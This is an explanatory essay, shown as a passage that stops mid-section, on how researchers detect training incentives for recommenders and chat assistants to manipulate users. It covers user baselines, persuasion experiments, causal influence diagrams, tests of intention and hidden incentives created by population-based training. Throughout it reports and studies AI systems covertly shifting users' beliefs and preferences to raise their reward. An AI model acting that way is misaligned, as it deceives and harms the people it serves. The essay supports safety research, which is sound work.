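# Detecting incentives to manipulate users in a system's training objective

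## Why a changing user is hard to measure, and what an incentive is

Developers train chat assistants and recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees, by adjusting them to score well on some measure, such as the number of clicks or the approval of people who rate their answers. Sometimes a system can raise its score by changing what its users believe or want, because the changed users may click more or approve more readily. Training can then produce a system that changes people even though nobody asked for that. AI safety researchers discuss this problem as manipulation. They look for it by measuring people before and after they use a system, or by inspecting the training set-up to work out whether changing the user would raise the score.

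Inspecting a system's training objective is appealing because it seems to require no measurements of anyone. Measuring users becomes difficult once their own standards start to change.

### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. This is already awkward, because the assistant can't follow either request without overriding the other.

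Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction in training than encouraging good habits. The assistant then best meets its objective by ignoring her first request and supporting her eating fast food, and Alice ends up sincerely satisfied.

The earlier Alice may well be horrified by the outcome and say the assistant manipulated her, while the later Alice endorses what happened and says it didn't. Neither is obviously the right judge. People change their minds about diets for decent reasons, and an assistant that held Alice to one request forever would also be flawed. But a satisfaction survey at the end records only the later Alice's answers, which the assistant has already shaped.

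The user state is whatever in a person shapes their responses to the system, such as preferences, beliefs, moods and habits. A user baseline is the recorded or estimated state that an investigator compares with a later one. Alice's baseline could be her state at an earlier time, or the state she would be in now without the assistant. The second can't be observed directly.

### What an outcome study measures

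Experimenters commonly work around the missing Alice by comparing groups of people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the topic, the scale measured support for a policy, how to split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or preference between two fictitious food supplements. About a third of the participants then read static cards on the topic. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which covertly pursued the goal of arguing for one side. For half of those who chatted, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics (explicit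 steering). For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive (non-explicit steering). Afterwards, participants marked their position again and faced choices with apparent stakes, such as signing a petition or giving part of their bonus payment to a civic group. The researchers explained at the end that the group did not exist.

A belief counts as strengthened if it moves further in the direction it already had, say from 60 to 90, and as flipped if it crosses the midpoint towards the side that the model or the cards argued for. The results are odds ratios that compare the chat group with the card group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beliefs strengthen in 40 of 100 people who chat and in 25 of 100 who read cards. The odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, so the ratio is 2. If better cards had strengthened beliefs in 40 readers, the ratio would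 be 1, even though the model was the same.

The researchers also counted manipulative cues in what the model wrote. They picked eight, among them appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, and had another language model look for them in the public-policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. (The 8.8% comes from a model with a covert goal to persuade, so it is no estimate for everyday use.)

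More cues did not reliably produce a larger effect. In public policy, both chat groups strengthened their beliefs and agreed to sign petitions more often than the card group did, but the two chat groups did not differ significantly from each other. Explicit steering was more effective at strengthening beliefs in finance and at flipping them in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side, while disparaging a group of people was associated with more. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, they make it hard to treat a count of manipulative-looking sentences as a substitute for measuring how people change.

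The card group is the baseline, and the cards were themselves one-sided, so the odds ratios compare persuasion by chat with persuasion by card. In the health studies, the model without explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually effective, possibly because participants took them for focus-group reviews. The same model would have looked more persuasive in a comparison with less effective cards.

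Within one session, this design establishes that the chat moved people relative to the cards. Random assignment gives each group much the same mix of user states at the start, and little else happens to anyone between the two marks on the scale. The experiment cannot settle whose judgment of the change should count.

### Months of use

Most people who worry about AI manipulation have in mind something like Alice's case, which takes longer than a session. The baseline is much harder to maintain over months.

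*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes an experiment run in collaboration with OpenAI. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. They were asked at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, and their preferences shifted towards AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which allows a fair comparison between topics. But all three groups talked to ChatGPT, so a shift they share can only be measured against the same people's answers four weeks earlier. The news they read, their conversations with friends and any other chatbots they used in those weeks could also have contributed to it.

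A separate comparison group helps less than one might hope. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 60 "baseline users" for five weeks, whom the researchers told to use the internet and AI as they normally would. This was sensible, because asking people to give up AI for five weeks would have made them unusual in a different way, but it means that the baseline includes ordinary AI use.

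Populations also change over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people surveyed in three waves over more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. The rise is small and near the bottom of the scale, but a dependence score that was average in the first wave was below average by the last, so any warning threshold based on the first wave goes out of date.

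Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm on purpose in order to measure it. And when they study deployed systems, they are observing people whom those systems have already changed. For both reasons, they have reason to examine the training set-up, which they can do before a system is released.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that bring more reward. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to what happens after an action, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when the system picks an action. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

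$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward and $H$ the horizon. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. A myopic system has $H=1$: it gets credit only for the immediate reward.

Developers train most chat assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward function that predicts those judgements. They then train the model further to give answers that the function scores highly.

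The formula doesn't distinguish the user from the rest of the world. If a user's opinions affect future clicks, those opinions are part of $s_t$, and an action that increases reward by changing them counts like any other action that increases reward.

### Russell's worry about predictable users

Social media platforms typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the platform presents. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such an algorithm can do better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by learning what they like and showing them that, because predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way.

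A toy example with invented numbers shows how the incentive to change a user depends on the horizon. Suppose that a feed shows one item a day to a moderate reader, who clicks on 50% of ordinary items. He clicks on only 30% of partisan items at first, but after seeing them for twenty days he becomes a partisan and clicks on 80%. Compared with showing ordinary items, the feed loses four clicks over the first twenty days and then gains 0.3 a day, so it breaks even after a little over 33 days. Converting the reader therefore earns the higher reward if the horizon is 34 days or more, while showing the ordinary item earns more if the horizon is one day.

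Russell went further and counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his claim bold and asked for the evidence. That is a fair request. Even if an objective rewards making users predictable, we need data about people to know whether real feeds have done so.

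Russell's argument also depends on the system getting credit for later clicks, but maximising click-through can just as well mean maximising the next click. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that many platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-term metrics and stronger reinforcement learning, partly to reduce clickbait. If they were still considering it in 2023, Russell's mechanism may have described the feeds companies were planning better than it described the feeds of 2019.

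Russell's question has held up better than his diagnosis. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) explicitly ties the question to long horizons, which give a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell is more cautious about politics, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and he lists removing such incentives among the field's open problems.

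### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An incentive to change users does not by itself amount to manipulation. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues distinguish four things that definitions of manipulation tend to conflate.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The incentive depends on the whole training set-up, including the data. For example, a language model can learn manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and web pages, and someone who read only the objective would miss that source.

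Intent is about what the trained system does. In the paper's usage, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The word implies nothing here about minds or moral status. An incentive can exist without intent, because the system had too little data or training to find the behaviour that the objective rewards, or settled on another strategy. A system that tries random actions may also do something covert and harmful once by accident, and calling that manipulation seems too lax a use of the word.

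Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Covertness is hard to test for because asking people whether a system changed them nudges them towards yes, and the designers may not understand the system's strategies either.

Defining harm raises the same problem as Alice's case. Under one definition that the paper discusses, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, which again requires a comparison with a person who never existed. Carroll and colleagues reject the easier option of using the user's initial state as the baseline and counting any significant departure from it as harm. People change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. A program that orders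 maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

Of the four, only the incentive seems possible to establish without observing any users. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system with random initial settings could in principle manipulate someone by luck without one. The paper nonetheless predicts that training incentives will account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is the reason for checking incentives. One can do so by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, and looking for a path from the system's decisions through the user to the reward.

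Running that search may still require knowledge of users. Carroll and colleagues concede that incentives depend on how much power a system has over people. If its outputs barely affect anyone, changing people will rarely be worth the effort. The result of the toy calculation depended on a fact about readers, namely whether twenty days of partisan items really convert a moderate one.

The definition of influence can also reintroduce a baseline. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, say that any claim of influence must specify what the influence is relative to. They use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. This is a type of reference policy, a hypothetical way for the system to act that shows how the user would have developed otherwise. For a news feed, it is unclear what doing nothing would be. It could mean random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's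 feed or no platform at all, and a user might change differently after a year of each. So for every method said to detect or remove an incentive to change users, the first question is what an investigator must know about the user, or about a reference policy, before running the check.

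## A news feed drawn as a causal influence diagram

One way to run such a check is to draw the training set-up as a diagram and follow the arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) did this in *Agent Incentives*. Their example, which reduces Russell's worry to a few variables, is a feed that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the feed to use polarising content that makes the user click more predictably.

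In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from A to B means that A can directly affect B, and the arrows may not form a loop. The diagram for the feed has five nodes:

- Original user opinions: what the user thinks before the feed shows anything.
- Model of original opinions: the system's estimate of those opinions, with an arrow into it from the opinions themselves.
- Posts to show: the decision. The only arrow into it comes from the model, because the system has nothing else to go on when it chooses.
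- Influenced user opinions: what the user thinks after seeing the posts. Arrows run into this node from the original opinions and from the posts.
- Clicks: the reward, which depends on the posts and on the influenced opinions.

The diagram shows the user's opinions twice, before and after the user sees the feed, because a graph without loops cannot show one variable changing over time. The original opinions serve as a baseline, but one can draw the diagram without knowing what any user's opinions are.

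### Adding numbers to the drawing

The diagram contains no amounts, and without amounts we can't say which posts earn the most clicks. Everitt and colleagues add them with a structural causal influence model, or SCIM, which they write as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, and each of its variables can take finitely many values. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of random inputs, one per node, which stand for everything the diagram leaves out. $\mathbf{F}$ is a set of functions that compute each node's value from its random input and the nodes with arrows into it. $P$ is the probability distribution over the random inputs, which are independent of each other. The decision node has no function until a policy supplies one, and a policy is optimal if it maximises expected reward.

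This example uses the invented click rates from the earlier toy example. A user is either moderate or partisan, and the feed can show a slanted post or a balanced one. A moderate who sees the slanted post becomes a partisan. Otherwise the user doesn't change. A moderate clicks on the slanted post with probability 0.3 and a partisan with probability 0.8. Both click on the balanced post with probability 0.5. The user changes before deciding whether to click, which is unrealistically fast, but it lets one decision represent weeks of reading.

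We can picture the random input to clicks as a number drawn from 1 to 10. A partisan clicks on the slanted post if the number is 8 or lower, a moderate if it is 3 or lower, and either of them clicks on the balanced post if it is 5 or lower. We use a draw instead of just listing the three probabilities because fixing the draw leaves nothing random, so we can ask what this same user would have done with a different opinion. The definition of an incentive relies on such questions.

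### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose the user starts out moderate and the system's model of him is correct. A feed that maximises clicks shows the slanted post because it gets 0.8 clicks on average, while the balanced post gets 0.5. We can't yet tell from this whether changing the user contributed to the choice, because some posts get more clicks without changing him.

To find out, we can keep the slanted post on the screen but hold the user's opinion where the balanced post would have left it. He is still moderate, so the slanted post earns a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The feed gets the other 0.5 through the change in his opinion.

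Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable $X$, in a situation where the system observes $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward and $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ takes that value and everything else goes as it does under $\pi^*$. In the example, $X$ is the influenced opinion, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is a model that correctly records the user as a moderate, and $d$ is the balanced post. The left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.8, so the incentive exists.

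The formula doesn't state where $d$ comes from. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, specifies that the two sides must differ for at least one alternative decision $d$. So the definition does compare how the user turned out with how they would have turned out otherwise, and the balanced post serves as the reference action. This comparison is fairly undemanding because nobody has to decide which alternative counts as "doing nothing". One can check whether any post the feed could have shown makes a difference, but this requires knowing what opinion the user would have ended up with after each post.

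Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They picture the system making its decision in two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and another that affects everything else. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if the first copy can influence the reward. For the feed, the first copy of the post would shape the user's opinion, and the second would appear on the screen for the user to click.

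The incentive exists only if the system can affect $X$. Suppose the slanted post converted only half of the moderates who saw it. The feed would then earn more from users who had been partisan from the start, so it would gain from being able to set users' original opinions. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has positive value of control. But no post can change what a user thought before seeing it. Carey and colleagues complained that earlier definitions counted cases like this as incentives. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

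The formula has a "not equal" sign where one might expect a "less than". An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the reward depends on what the system does to the user, and this can be a reason to leave the user alone. If we change the invented numbers so that partisans click on slanted posts with probability 0.45 and on balanced posts with probability 0.2, and leave the moderates as they were, the best policy for a moderate user is now the balanced post, which earns 0.5. If we hold his opinion where the slanted post would have left it, the balanced post earns only 0.2. The two sides differ, so there is an incentive on his opinion under the formula, although the best policy leaves his opinion alone.

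### What the arrows can settle

Developers of a real feed don't have a table of click probabilities for every combination of user and post. The main result about instrumental control incentives is useful because it does without one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

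from the decision to the reward that passes through $X$ (the dashed arrows stand for any number of steps). In the feed diagram, the influenced opinions are on such a path, and so, trivially, are the clicks. The original opinions and the model of them are not.

The criterion is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ is the same as $X$ whatever $d$ is. If no path leads from $X$ to the reward, setting $X$ to another value doesn't change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

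The rule is also complete, which means that if the path is there, at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. To prove this, one constructs a case where the decision changes $X$ and the reward depends on $X$. So no other rule based only on the arrows could correctly exclude more incentives. A particular system with the path may still not have the incentive.

The diagram can permit an incentive that the feed doesn't have. With the invented numbers, this happens when the user is partisan from the start and the feed still earns reward for real clicks. The diagram and its path are the same, and the feed still shows the slanted post at 0.8. But the user is partisan whichever post he sees, so holding his opinion where the balanced post would have left it changes nothing, and the feed has no incentive to influence him.

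The search for a path is the part of the check that needs no user baseline. It requires a list of variables and a judgement about which can affect which, but not what a particular user believed last year or how far he has moved since. The arrow from opinions to clicks follows from rewarding clicks, since a person has to do the clicking. The arrow from posts to opinions rests on the assumption that what people read can affect what they think. Claiming that this feed has the incentive also requires the click probabilities and the opinion that each post would have produced.

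Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of two incentives, so a feed that gains one click in a million by changing readers' opinions is classified the same way as one that depends on doing so. The causal relationships also have to be known, though they argue that design choices often determine them, as with the arrow into clicks. They also note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams.

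A further problem, which I think is more serious in practice, is that the path will nearly always exist. Any reward that comes from people's reactions depends on their state, and almost anything a system shows people can affect their state. Even a program that orders maths exercises has such a path. A developer therefore learns little new from a positive result, but a negative result is very useful because it holds for every user and every set of probabilities.

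### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues use the criterion to suggest a redesign that removes the feed's incentive to influence the user's opinions. The developers train a separate model of the user's original opinions and freeze it. The feed then earns reward for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. In the new diagram, predicted clicks depend on the posts and on the model of original opinions. Posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. The feed still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to pick posts that suit the user.

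With the same invented numbers, the frozen model of a moderate user predicts 0.3 clicks for the slanted post and 0.5 for the balanced one. The feed shows the balanced post, and the user stays moderate.

The model of a user who starts out partisan predicts 0.8 and 0.5, so he gets the slanted post:

| User at the start | Reward | Slanted post | Balanced post | Feed shows | Incentive on his opinion |
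|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Real clicks | 0.8 | 0.5 | Slanted | Yes |
| Moderate | Predicted clicks | 0.3 | 0.5 | Balanced | No |
| Partisan | Real clicks | 0.8 | 0.5 | Slanted | No |
| Partisan | Predicted clicks | 0.8 | 0.5 | Slanted | No |

The redesigned feed treats the two users differently only because the model recorded them differently. Now imagine that they are the same man, a moderate whom an older version of the feed turned into a partisan last year. If the developers froze the model before that happened, the new feed shows him balanced posts. If they froze it last week, he gets slanted ones. Both versions pass the path check. The user baseline has come back as a date on which to take the snapshot, and the diagram can't help with choosing it. (A snapshot also goes stale when people change for reasons of their own, and rewarding a system for serving someone's old preferences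 can lock him into them.)

Taking an accurate snapshot is difficult. Suppose the developers train the click predictor on records of what moderate users did after the feed showed them slanted posts. In our example, those users became partisan before they clicked, so the records show a click rate of 0.8. The predictor learns 0.8, the feed shows slanted posts to moderates, the moderates become partisan, and the prediction comes true. Comparing predictions with real clicks would therefore never expose the mistake. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must capture whether the original user would click, leaving out the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered it on its own. That works if it takes many posts to convert someone, but not if one is enough, as in the toy example.

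Even a perfectly accurate frozen model doesn't protect the user from side effects. Suppose a moderate user clicks on slanted posts with probability 0.6. The model predicts this correctly, and the feed shows him the slanted post because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. He becomes partisan, although the feed had no incentive to change his views. Everitt and colleagues point out that the formal definition deliberately excludes such effects. Every optimal policy might push a variable in the same direction even though the variable has no influence on reward.

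A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, an Alignment Forum post about this design, reasonably asked whether the design actually stops the system from manipulating opinions. It stops reward from depending on changes in the user's opinions, but whether those opinions change less depends on which posts happen to suit his original ones. The same question applies to path-specific objectives, a later proposal that extends the idea to other kinds of reward.

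### Only one decision

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but a feed makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues say that a single decision is enough to model supervised learning, the contextual bandit (where a system makes a choice, gets a reward and starts afresh) and the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. Their later post describes two ways to treat a long series of decisions as one, both with drawbacks.

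One way to draw the diagram is to treat the entire policy, with its rules for every day and every kind of user, as a single decision. This makes it easy to see the path from the feed through the user's opinion to his clicks. But a developer can no longer tell which of the policy's decisions the incentive applies to, or when changing users' opinions starts to increase clicks.

The alternative is to analyse one day's post and assume that all the other posts follow fixed rules, but the result then depends on those rules. If the feed always shows balanced posts from tomorrow onwards, turning a moderate into a partisan today brings no extra clicks later, because both kinds of user click on balanced posts equally often. If the feed instead shows partisans slanted posts and moderates balanced ones from tomorrow, it gets 0.8 clicks a day from a partisan and 0.5 from a moderate, so converting a moderate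 today increases later clicks. In a real feed, training adjusts the later choices too, so it is hard to justify holding them fixed.

Systems with several parts that learn together are a more worrying case. Reinforcement learning often uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose scores for those actions serve as the actor's reward. In a diagram of the actor's decision, the state of the world isn't on any path to that score, so the path check finds no incentive to control the state. But training also adjusts the critic to predict the real reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the actor therefore behaves as if it were trying to control the state, even though it doesn't meet the single-decision criterion for such an incentive.

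The redesigned feed resembles this arrangement, with the click predictor as the critic. The check holds as long as the predictor stays frozen. If the developers regularly retrain it on the clicks of people who have been reading the feed, changes in those people affect later predictions, and a diagram of a single day's choice won't show this. Everitt and colleagues say that the single-decision criterion can be relied on only if no other part of the set-up adapts to the change under consideration. Retraining the predictor would break that condition.

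### From incentive to intention

Incentives are a property of the training set-up, but accusations of manipulation are usually about what a system is trying to do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal discussion of chatbots, treats incentive and intention as separate elements of manipulation and finds both difficult to prove. It suggests imputing them to an AI system from the designers' aims, the nature of the product or the foreseeable effects. Causal diagrams offer a more direct method, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, worked out how much it can establish.

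Their basic idea is that a system intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

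Formally, a system that follows policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the reward the system expects from $\pi$. The right side is the reward it would expect from $\hat{\pi}$ if, in the chance settings $W$, the outcomes $\mathbf{Y}$ were the same as under $\pi$. $\mathbf{Y}$ and $W$ may contain only what is necessary, which keeps side effects out. The policy $\hat{\pi}$ must come from a set of reference policies that the system could have followed instead.

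Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. If no path runs from the decision through an outcome to the reward, the system doesn't intend that outcome under any policy, optimal or not. In the redesigned feed, a user turning partisan is such an outcome, like the neighbour's car. If there is a path, the system intends the outcome for some functions, some probabilities and some policy, so the path alone doesn't show whether a given system does.

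In one of the paper's examples, a recommender earns reward when the user watches something. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. The user watches anything that matches the preference and also anything addictive, so matching the preference and showing addictive content both earn the maximum reward every time. Both policies use the same path in the diagram to get the user to watch. Neither the diagram nor the reward determines which one a developer ends up with, so the outcome depends on accidents of training.

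The original feed, which earns real clicks, is an example of how an incentive can also exist without intention in this sense. It shows a moderate user the slanted post and earns 0.8. Suppose the only alternative is the balanced post, and the user is guaranteed to turn partisan either way. The balanced post still earns only 0.5, so the feed doesn't count as intending to make him partisan. Now suppose the reference policies also include a second slanted post, with the same click rates but too mild to convert anybody. It would normally earn 0.3 from a moderate, but with his conversion guaranteed it earns 0.8, as much as the post the feed chose, so the feed now counts as intending to change him. The feed shows him the same post in both cases, so whether it counts as intending to change him depends on which reference policies it is compared with.

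Applying these results to questions of intention also requires a diagram of the world as the trained system represents it, including the goal it pursues. The developers' diagram describes the training set-up, which may not match. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it to the end. The coin was on the path to reward in training, but the system had learned a different goal. A system trained on predicted clicks could likewise end up pursuing something that isn't in the developers' diagram. A missing path in that diagram therefore shows that the training objective gives no incentive to manipulate users, but it is only some evidence that the trained system doesn't intend to.

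A system's own model of the world is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that checks whether the system acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed. They tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the earlier reply was meant to get the user to seek help.

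The test can mislead in both directions. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. With the toy feed, the test errs the other way. If we guarantee that the user is partisan, the feed still shows slanted posts, because 0.8 is still higher than 0.5. Its behaviour doesn't change, so the test finds no intention to convert anyone, although five of every eight clicks the feed earns from moderate users depend on converting them.

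## Hidden incentives in a recommender trained one step at a time

A developer who worries that a feed will change its readers' opinions could reward it only for the next click. If opinions change only after that click, a diagram of this set-up has no path from today's post through tomorrow's opinions to today's reward, so the feed passes a check for such paths. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that systems trained this way can still learn to change their surroundings in ways that increase later rewards. This happened with the reward unchanged, after adding only a tuning procedure that trains several systems side by side and keeps the best.

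### Making users easier to predict

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or, as Russell feared, by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained on summer data also gets different inputs when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

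A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who its users are, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. It can also change what a given reader clicks on. Neither change is necessarily bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions wrong by preventing the collisions it predicts.

In the paper's terms, an incentive is hidden from a learner (a system in training) if the learner wouldn't pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training; otherwise it is revealed. Training on the next click can hide the incentive to change readers without removing it. Changed readers would still produce better scores later, and another part of the training process may respond to those scores.

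Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. Several learners train in parallel, which is called the inner loop. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop compares their scores, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy includes everything the original learner has learned. If a learner happens to have a habit that improves its surroundings and thereby raises its later scores, the habit can spread through the population even though the inner loop never rewarded it.

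### A game against one's own last move

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues wrote what programmers call unit tests, small checks of a single property. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
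| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like giving up clicks today to turn a reader into someone who will click more later. A learner that is supposed to be myopic should defect, so cooperating counts as failing the test.

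The learner consists of a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely if reward follows, and counted only the immediate reward. Learners trained with this method alone almost always passed. With population-based training added, they often failed, especially with large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals.

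This is surprising because the outer loop scored each learner only on the last round of an interval, and nothing in the procedure added up reward over time. Learners cooperated even when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner's reward depends on its previous move, and a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round.

An example adapted from the paper shows this. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. Apart from that first switch, only copying changes the learners. In the next round the copy also earns 1/2, because the previous move in its game was to cooperate, but the original defector now earns −1/2. A round later both defectors earn −1/2, the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop starts copying cooperators over the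 defectors.

An outer loop that does add up reward over time can also cause failures. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, trained on the total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

Q-learning failed without any outer loop. It keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But this learner usually repeats its previous move, so its average for defecting comes mostly from defecting twice in a row (−1/2), and its average for cooperating mostly from cooperating twice in a row (0). In 10 of 30 runs, it went on cooperating most of the time, although only immediate rewards counted. Krueger and colleagues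 had given the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect, so the 10 in 30 result shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

In the other unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers instead of playing a game. Both numbers average zero, so the best immediate guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. Learners given ordinary training again passed the test, while those given population-based training often failed.

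Neither test needs users or a user baseline, because the experimenters built each world and know which action sacrifices reward now for reward later. A developer can use the tests to learn about a training method, but not about real readers.

### A platform with ten types of reader

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network, uses the user's type to predict which article they will click on. It puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The recommender trains only on whether it predicted that click.

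Each recommendation also changes the users. If a user of type $x$ sees an article of type $\hat{y}$ at the top, then

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + \alpha_2$$

Here $g_x$ is the loyalty of users of that type, which determines how often they come back, and $W_{x,\hat{y}}$ is their interest in that kind of article. Loyalty rises when the top article suits them and can fall when it doesn't. Interest in whatever the recommender shows always rises, and the simulation then rescales the user type's interests to keep them from growing without limit. Krueger and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003, so loyalty changes faster than interests.

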